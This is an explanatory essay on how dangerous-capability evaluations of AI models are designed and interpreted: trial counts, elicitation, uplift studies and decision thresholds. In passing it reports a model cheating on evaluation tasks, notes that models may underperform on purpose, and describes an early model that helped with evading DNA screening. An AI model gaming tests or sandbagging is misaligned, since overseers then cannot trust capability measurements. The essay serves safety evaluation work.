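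Rearranging the formula also gives a safety margin. For a 95% chance that the alarm has gone off by the time a model reaches the threshold, the alarm must be set below the threshold by about 3 divided by the detection rate. The figures for the strong tests correspond to a rate of about 2, so their alarm should be set at level 3.5. The weak tests have a rate of about 0.5 and would need a margin of 6 points, which is more than the distance from zero to the threshold, so no alarm score would be low enough.

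Bova and colleagues ask how evaluators should divide a limited budget. If evaluators test only near the level that current models seem to have reached, each estimate is somewhat too low, and the underestimates accumulate because each one guides where to test next. A sudden jump in danger can then take models past every test the evaluators have built. If they test only at the threshold, they will be ready to detect models crossing it but won't see them approaching. Developers and governments then get no warning in time to prepare, and may even relax because no test is turning positive. Setting the threshold too high would make this worse, since harm could begin before anyone was testing for it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that evaluators who start late need to invest more in less time to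 have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research may be a real case of lag. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and in November it declared the threshold met. METR's study gives a best estimate that Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, some ten months before the August statement. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought on reading the study that the threshold had already been crossed. However, a change in slope takes months to distinguish from noise, and the low end of METR's range is 1.3 times the earlier pace, which would mean the pace had not doubled.

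Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They assume that tests never indicate a danger that isn't there. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows how easily this assumption can fail, since counting the cheating as success could credit the model with skills it lacks. They also assume that evaluators know how reliably their tests detect danger at each level. They looked at real evaluations by METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, but found no straightforward way to work out detection rates from them.

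The most important assumption is that danger runs along a single scale, so that a model able to do something severe can also do everything milder. The task-length example also assumes this. METR's November update gives a reason to doubt it. Models did well on long tasks whose answers a computer can check, but when they designed new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single number for such a model would overstate its judgment or understate its coding ability.

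Developers can partly deal with this by giving each danger its own scale and alarm, as their policies already do for weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. But Bova and colleagues point out that several dangerous capabilities together can be worse than the same level of each alone. A model might stay below the alarms for hacking and for working without supervision, yet be able to carry out an attack that needs moderate levels of both. No safety margin on either scale would cover that unless evaluators also tested the two abilities together.

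## What a negative result shows

When a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task, evaluators can calculate how often it might still succeed. The calculation assumes that the test resembles real use, and showing that it does is much harder than doing the calculation. Some researchers conclude that evaluations cannot show, at a stated level of confidence, that a model is below a capability threshold. Others think they can if the model is weak enough.

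### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. It will then fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a 5% success rate fails 20 times in a row in 36% of cases, so 20 failures are poor evidence that the rate is below 5%. With 59 attempts, the chance of failing every time drops just under 5%, and an evaluator can rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence. After n failures and no successes, the highest rate still open is:

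upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3 ÷ n, which doctors call the rule of three and use for complications that have not yet occurred in any patient. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding there is no risk.

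The table gives the upper bound for several numbers of trials, and the chance that a user of a model at that bound succeeds at least once.

| Failures, with no success | Success rate still open | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

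The success rate that matters therefore depends on how often a user can retry. Someone attacking a computer network may make 50 attempts in a day and see at once whether one has worked. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks for each attempt and run out of materials after a few. To show with 95% confidence that a user with 50 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 2,920 failures, or roughly 50 times 59, because each set of 50 attempts counts as a single trial.

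The 95% figure, like the sensitivity of a medical test, describes how the test performs on models that have the capability. It is not the chance that a particular model is safe.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a general version of this test. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, counts the successes in n trials, and checks whether a model at the threshold would be likely to succeed so rarely. Ruling out a 5% rate requires 59 trials if none succeed and 93 if one does.

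They also derive a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this reduces the number of trials by up to 40% on average. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will clear dangerous models too often.

Testing for many capabilities creates more chances for error. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold rate, ten separate tests at 95% confidence would have a 40% chance of wrongly ruling out at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections, Bonferroni and Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which for ten tests raises the number of trials needed to rule out a 5% rate from 59 to 104. The Simes correction is less strict. A developer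 who releases a model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need a correction, because a model with a dangerous capability would have to pass the test for that capability.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the evaluators had run too few trials to support their conclusions at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even though their models often perform strongly on the tests.

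Running more trials of the same kind soon becomes impractical when the harm is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight test suites for harmful behaviour and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a result with no harmful answers still leaves open a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%. Suppose an evaluator considers it equally likely that a model produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without harm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

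A single trial of a more thorough test can provide much more evidence. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. The benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Evaluators could estimate the 90% figure by running the same attack on models they know have the capability. Such models exist for many hacking skills, but not for a level of danger that no model has reached.

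### Testing a long task in steps

Models rarely complete a whole dangerous project in a test, so evaluators may divide the project into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a record of only failures implies about a user who makes many attempts. The answer depends on how much progress the user loses after a failure.

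In one example, a task has four milestones and the model fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, these results are compatible with a success rate as high as 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the model would pass all four in a row about once in 16,600 tries. If every failure sends the user back to the start, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each attempt at a milestone separately. That limit falls to 10 attempts if the user keeps the milestones already passed.

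The same test results are much less reassuring about someone collecting equipment over several months, who can carry on after a mistake, than about an intruder who has to start again each time defenders expel them for one.

Dividing the task also makes better use of a small number of trials. After forty failures at the whole task, the model's success rate on it could still be as high as 8.8%. After forty failures at each of the four parts, that limit applies to each part, which makes the limit for the whole task much lower. This calculation assumes that the model cannot skip a milestone or find another route, and that its chance of success at each milestone never exceeds the rate in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check these assumptions.

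### What more trials cannot fix

The requirement about earlier events fails if some users have a lasting advantage over others. Suppose one user in ten finds a prompt that makes the model succeed at everything, while the model always fails for the rest. Tests with a new user each time would show a 10% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying the rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the true figure is 10%, because the same users pass both.

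Repeating a task can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a model attempts 30 tasks ten times each and fails every time, the 300 failures rule out a 1% success rate only if the attempts are independent. If the model does the same thing every time it sees a given task, there are only 30 independent trials, and a success rate of up to 9.5% remains possible. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly warns that, in tests of software that reads financial documents, several pages from one statement are not several independent trials.

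A model may also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the hazardous ability. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that focuses on attacks against industrial control systems. The model failed, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show it was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a newer version of the same model solved both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish.

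A model may also underperform on purpose, and more trials of the same kind would not necessarily reveal it.

### How much better elicitation raises scores

Even on representative tasks, a negative result applies only to the effort that evaluators made, and recent measurements suggest that the elicitation shortfall can be large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that cyber results depend on how many tokens (fragments of text) an agent may process. With 2.5 million tokens per task, leading models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, the task length rose to about 14 hours. The invented safety-margin example was based on a determined user doubling the horizon. A sevenfold increase, as in AISI's results, would lower the example's alarm score from 9.4 hours to 2.7.

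The number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the task would take a person, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model AISI tested could complete a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours. Newer models also gain more from a larger limit than older ones do. Over the past year, the measured trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps using the same small limit may therefore underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

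McFadyen and colleagues, also from AISI, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the usual one and, separately, the gain from letting a model submit more answers after its first.

| Benchmark | Usual limit → new limit | Gain from more tokens | Gain from further answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
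| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The software benchmarks gained little from more tokens partly because their usual limits were already high. HealthBench shows that a score can stop rising under one method and still rise under another. But these gains count the best answer a model submitted, and a real user may not be able to tell which answer is best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

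A better scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, can also improve performance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI systems built scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. The scaffolds raised its average accuracy from 49% to 76%, and all 57 runs with a scaffold beat the model on its own. With the best scaffold, it outperformed the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a small model is harmless because they have cleared a larger one under weaker elicitation.

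Evaluators may not have time to build good scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and did less tuning for the others. METR treats the resulting horizons as lower bounds.

The gains range from almost nothing to a factor of seven, so no single correction covers them all. AISI is trying to find the smallest token budget that gives an informative result by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks as the budget grows. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so testing at that budget didn't reveal their limit.

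### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current methods cannot solve this problem. A model that completes a task has shown that it has the ability, but when a model fails, evaluators know only that they didn't get it to succeed. They have no principled way to tell whether they have found its best performance. Evaluations can therefore establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

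Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind in an early test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several. They add that a model with some of the skills needed for a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in a user's prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies assumptions evaluators must make before they can treat a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. They must assume that they have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and that they have elicited the model's abilities adequately. The second assumption is false if an attacker can find a route that avoids the tested skill.

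Barnett and Thiergart accept that these assumptions might be justified for misuse by people. Evaluators then only have to get more out of the model than attackers can, and the developer can help by giving them a version without safety training or letting them train it further. Evaluators may well outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a government with its own experts, and they lose most of their advantage if the weights are public or stolen. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations were missing important threats or abilities.

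Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about a model that acts harmfully on its own. It might use abilities that no human knows how to draw out, so testing would need to reveal something close to its true limit. They also doubt that an early alarm will be reliable for future models. It works only if some milder ability appears well before the dangerous one, and both might appear at once if they have a common cause. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

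A test score is only a lower bound on a model's capability, so a failed test cannot prove that the capability is absent. This is a less convincing reason to treat all failures as weak evidence. GPT-4 Turbo could already exploit some flaws when it scored 5%, so a cautious evaluator would not have ruled out the ability. The case shows that a low score can rise dramatically, which is a reason to keep a wide margin below the threshold. It doesn't show that better prompting can turn a model with no relevant skill into an expert attacker.

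*Safety Cases* (2024) rates capability evaluations as potentially strong evidence of safety when a model falls short of the danger threshold by a large margin. Its example is GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even there, it is hard to rule out that some future scaffold would make an existing model dangerous, which is why the margin must be large. The approach becomes less useful as models improve, since an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

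AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes how to argue that a model lacks the capabilities for dangerous cyberattacks. Developers first specify who might attack what, and by which method. They then focus on the easiest harmful actions, assuming that a model that cannot do those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. For each action, they choose simpler test tasks and must explain why failure on those tasks is informative and why the elicitation was good enough. AISI considers this a good argument for models with low capabilities but says confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold.

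### Clearing a model without an exact threshold

A developer can sometimes make this argument without knowing where the threshold is. Suppose again that experts place the dangerous time horizon anywhere from 20 to 80 hours, and that a model scores 30 minutes. The score might be too low by a factor of 3.5, as the upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests when cheating counts as failure. A user might also get seven times as much out of the model, and two months of development might multiply the result by 1.41:

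0.5 hours × 3.5 × 7 × 1.41 ≈ 17 hours

This is below even the lowest proposed threshold, so the experts can all agree to clear the model until the next test without settling their disagreement. With the same allowances, a model can be cleared with a score of up to about 35 minutes if the threshold is 20 hours, and up to about 2.3 hours if it is 80 hours. The exact threshold affects the decision only for models that score between 35 minutes and 2.3 hours. A model that scores above 2.3 hours cannot be cleared under any of the disputed thresholds unless evaluators reduce the allowances, for instance by improving their elicitation.

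The calculation holds only if the range is wide enough and the time horizon measures the relevant danger. A 30-minute horizon would provide little reassurance if a model could help with an attack by using a skill that the tasks do not require.

Fewer of the leading models can now be cleared this way. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the change in early 2025. Lawrence Chan of METR said that developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify release, but the scores were rising quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview could already correct 75% of the errors in a test of laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts corrected with internet access. The researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that within a year developers would no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities.

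For cyberattacks, that argument was no longer available to OpenAI by September 2026, when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

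## What a positive result shows

When a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, evaluators often can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the test was too easy. Luca Righetti described this problem in August 2024 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, using an imagined AI company whose model scores among the top 1% in biology olympiads. Sceptics reply that the model only repeats what anyone could look up, so the company asks experts to write harder questions. When the model passes those, the sceptics point out that knowing facts is different from fixing an experiment that has gone wrong. A model that can troubleshoot experiments may still be unable to teach someone with no lab experience.

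A model's failure at any step is reassuring, but a model that passes is only given a harder test. Righetti warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every test then available, while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards.

### How much a pass is worth

In medical screening terms, an easy test has high sensitivity and low specificity. Nearly every dangerous model passes it, but so do many harmless ones. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The table uses invented pass rates to show how a test result should change that estimate.

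| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, early models | 99% | 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Same test, later models | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Harder test, later models | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |

The easy test is very good at ruling out danger in early models. Once almost every harmless model passes it too, a pass barely changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous. A pass on the harder test is much more informative, but a fifth of dangerous models fail it.

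Replacing an easy test with a harder one is reasonable. Medical screening programmes similarly confirm a positive result with a more specific test. But a doctor knows beforehand which result will lead to treatment, while a developer that chooses the next test only after its model has passed the last one can indefinitely postpone deciding which result requires action. Righetti wanted companies to agree in advance on tests realistic enough that passing them would clearly justify action.

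### Tests that leading models now pass

In biology, much of Righetti's forecast has come true. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, and experts score 22.1% on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the model scored 58%. The table shows this result, others from the same card, and one for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for biologists.

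| Test | Model | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 22.1% for the average expert |
| Two long virology tasks | Mythos 5.1 | 81% and 87% | 80%, Anthropic's benchmark of "notable capability" |
| Predicting measurements of RNA sequences | Mythos 5.1 | Above the 90th percentile of people tested | 57 people from the top of the US job market |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Mythos 5.1 | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 for "low concern" |
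| Knowledge of biological risks | GPT-Rosalind-6 | 85% | 80%, OpenAI's indicative threshold for High |

Mythos 5.1 failed only the DNA screening test, which Anthropic plans to retire. The company doubts that scores on it show whether the designs would work biologically.

The GPT-Rosalind-6 result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model refused 9.4% of the questions. It scored 78.3%, just below the threshold, with refusals counted as failures, and 85% with refusals counted as correct answers. The second count is meant to allow for knowledge that safety training may be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra, which refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3% with refusals counted as failures. Most of the 15-point difference therefore probably comes from refusals rather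 than from a difference in knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also includes tests of troubleshooting, the skill in which Righetti's imaginary company still had no pass. According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the threshold for High on three of four biology tests. OpenAI kept the model's High classification and released the model only to organisations it had approved. It also cautioned that the tests don't fully measure the ability to cause biological harm.

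Models are also passing tests in other fields. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. This is stronger evidence than a high score on a biology test, because breaking into a realistic network closely resembles the attack evaluators worry about. Someone who can answer questions about viruses still has to do the laboratory work. In AI research, recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic no longer gives those tests much weight and did not run them on Mythos 5.1.

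Developers have responded with harder tests, as Righetti expected. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three that OpenAI used in November. In the first, which is based on 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, the model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In the second, it must invent new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out alone. All three are labelled exploratory.

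For models that already score highly, another positive result may be less useful than a check on their safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model "highly capable" in biology but not distinctly better than earlier models. The finding SecureBio considered most consequential was that an early version, tested with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

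### Novices with models at a computer

A model's own score doesn't show how much it would help a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) measured that help with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked either with the leading models of early to mid-2025 or with only the internet, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between the two conditions. The other 47, who could program, each worked under only one.

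Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts without models. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on a test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31%, but lower on one about molecular biology.

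On many of the tests, however, the best model working alone did better than novices who could use several models. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues infer that novices don't yet use models as well as they could, so their results could improve with practice even if the models stayed the same.

Novices with models had no advantage on one long virology task, for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, one of the things models help with. They also note that participants knew whether they had access to models, which may have affected their effort.

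### A trial in a physical laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), with Righetti as a senior author, tested people on work much closer to the dangerous task. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates and all with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were switched off.

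Participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Before starting, everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not show a benefit from the models but could not rule out a large one.

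Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. The group with models also finished the task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

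Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that interval, so access to AI could have cut novices' chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

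For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so models could have lowered it by as much as 2 percentage points or raised it by as much as 9. In the earlier example of a government's tolerance for catastrophe, the highest limit was an added chance of 1 in 2,000 per attempt, or 0.05 points. Completing the trial's tasks is far from carrying out an attack, but an interval 11 points wide can't show that a model stays within such a limit.

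The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also looked at why models that do well on tests helped so little. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. A lack of practical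 skill was therefore probably not the only obstacle.

How long the result remains valid depends on why the novices failed. If they had failed only because they lacked manual skill, better models might have changed little. But wrong advice also contributed, and developers are working to eliminate it. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors with genetic sequences. Most of the models in the trial were older than GPT-5, which participants received only partway through. The researchers advise against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

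### Uplift trials as a reference standard

When a danger threshold concerns help to novices, an uplift trial measures that help directly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such trials should become a standard part of safety testing. They want each trial to compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's answer.

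Studies of how much a model helps people mainly measure the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. In public studies of biological threats, this ratio ranges from 0.94 for 15 teams planning attacks to 2.5 for people using Claude Opus 4 to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Two Anthropic trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of planning task produced different ratios, 2.1 and 1.5, and only the higher one was statistically significant.

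The ratio of success rates with and without the model is easy to compare across tasks but can be misleading about danger. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 gives a ratio of 5, while raising it from 10% to 20% gives a ratio of only 2 but adds far more risk per attempt. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, but in a small trial it could also mean that one person with the model got lucky.

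They also recommend that safety trials guard mainly against missing a real effect, which is worse in this setting than the false alarms that social science researchers mainly guard against. They propose choosing the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, such as fivefold, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

By the usual approximation, starting from the 6.6% success rate in the laboratory trial, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 45 people in each group, and detecting a doubling takes about 440. Hong and colleagues therefore had enough participants to detect a fivefold increase, and their intervals exclude an increase of that size but not a doubling. Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an increase would be dangerous, so interpreting even a well-run trial requires deciding where the threshold lies.

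Larger trials would be expensive. Righetti's ideal experiment would give each participant $50,000, access to a secure laboratory resembling a garage lab, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. With 880 participants, these budgets alone would total $44 million. The experiment resembles Karnofsky's limit evals, but Righetti expected readers to disagree about which virus to use and whether a 5% success rate would be alarming.

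Time limits trials more than money does. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how scores on cheap tests relate to uplift. Developers could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and run another trial only if the prediction exceeded a set level. But the Vaccaro review lists only nine evaluations, several without usable figures, and their tasks differ too much to support a reliable formula.

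Evaluators must also show that a harmless task is a good stand-in for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as the expertise and materials they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is weak because one result would explain only about 6% of the variation in the other. Researchers can check the prediction only between tasks that are safe to run, so applying it to a real weapon would still be a guess, though a better-informed one.

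Stand-in tasks can also leave out important obstacles. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, which made success easier than it would be for an attacker. But participants also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. It isn't clear which set of differences matters more.

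The right participants depend on the threshold. Undergraduates suit a threshold about novices, but Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. For that threshold, Anthropic reports an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell them from the other three, and one of those three beat a specialist's team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift directly.

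In an earlier Anthropic trial, people used models to write virology protocols. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. None of the protocols was complete. Fewer failures suggest more capable help, but Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so uplift may not rise with every release.

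### Which result would change a developer's mind

In 2025, the critic who argued that developers' reports mostly don't support their claims also complained that the companies rarely stated which result would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI, for example, described its models as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew they had not already reached that point. It ruled out dangerous hacking ability because its models had not done well enough on professional-level challenges. One model had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been high enough.

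The system cards of autumn 2026 partly address this complaint. OpenAI now has an indicative threshold of 80% on its biological knowledge test, and it treated GPT-Rosalind-6 as High after the model exceeded most of its thresholds. Anthropic gives a benchmark of notable capability for each of its automated biology tests, so readers can see which tests Mythos 5.1 passed. Several of these benchmarks are based on a comparison, such as experts' average score, but the card doesn't explain why the benchmark for the long virology tasks is 80%.

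The implications of a pass are less clear. For known weapons, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident. Anthropic applies the corresponding safeguards, so a more definite answer would change little in practice.

Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark on both of the automated tests that Anthropic considers relevant to CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, yet the company decided that the model had not crossed it. Anthropic describes such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and based its decision on weaknesses that experts noticed when they worked with the model. The model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave estimates without suitable caution.

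These are plausible reasons to doubt that Mythos 5.1 could replace a leading specialist. They are more informative than a bare statement that the model is below the threshold, and they suggest what kind of evidence would change Anthropic's conclusion. But the card doesn't specify how original the model's ideas would have to be, or how many experts would have to be impressed. The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating in biology was 2. In chemistry, two experts put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, but Anthropic doesn't state whether a single 4 would be enough to change its conclusion.

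The experts generally tested an earlier version of the model that was trained to refuse less. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than those of the finished model. The company observed similar weaknesses in the finished model and considers the results relevant, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence. It had already called its CB-2 judgment on the previous model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than for earlier models, according to a copy of that model's card titled *claude fable 5*.

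Anthropic's card defines the threshold for automated research more specifically. The company looked for a sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress, or for a model able to replace its researchers, and found neither. Outsiders could in principle check the first criterion, but Anthropic removed many of the relevant measurements from its public risk report.

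## Deciding when the threshold cannot be located

Tests often don't establish whether a model is dangerous, but its developer still has to decide which safeguards to use. The developer can decide without knowing exactly where the threshold is if it estimates the probability that the model has crossed it and compares the harm from using too few safeguards with the harm from using too many.

### Weighing the two mistakes

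A developer can put strong safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, at a cost of C1, or leave them off a dangerous model, at a cost of C2. If the model has crossed the threshold with probability p, adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving them off has an expected cost of p × C2. Adding them is the better choice when:

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

C2 includes only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, so safeguards that attackers can easily get round justify less expense.

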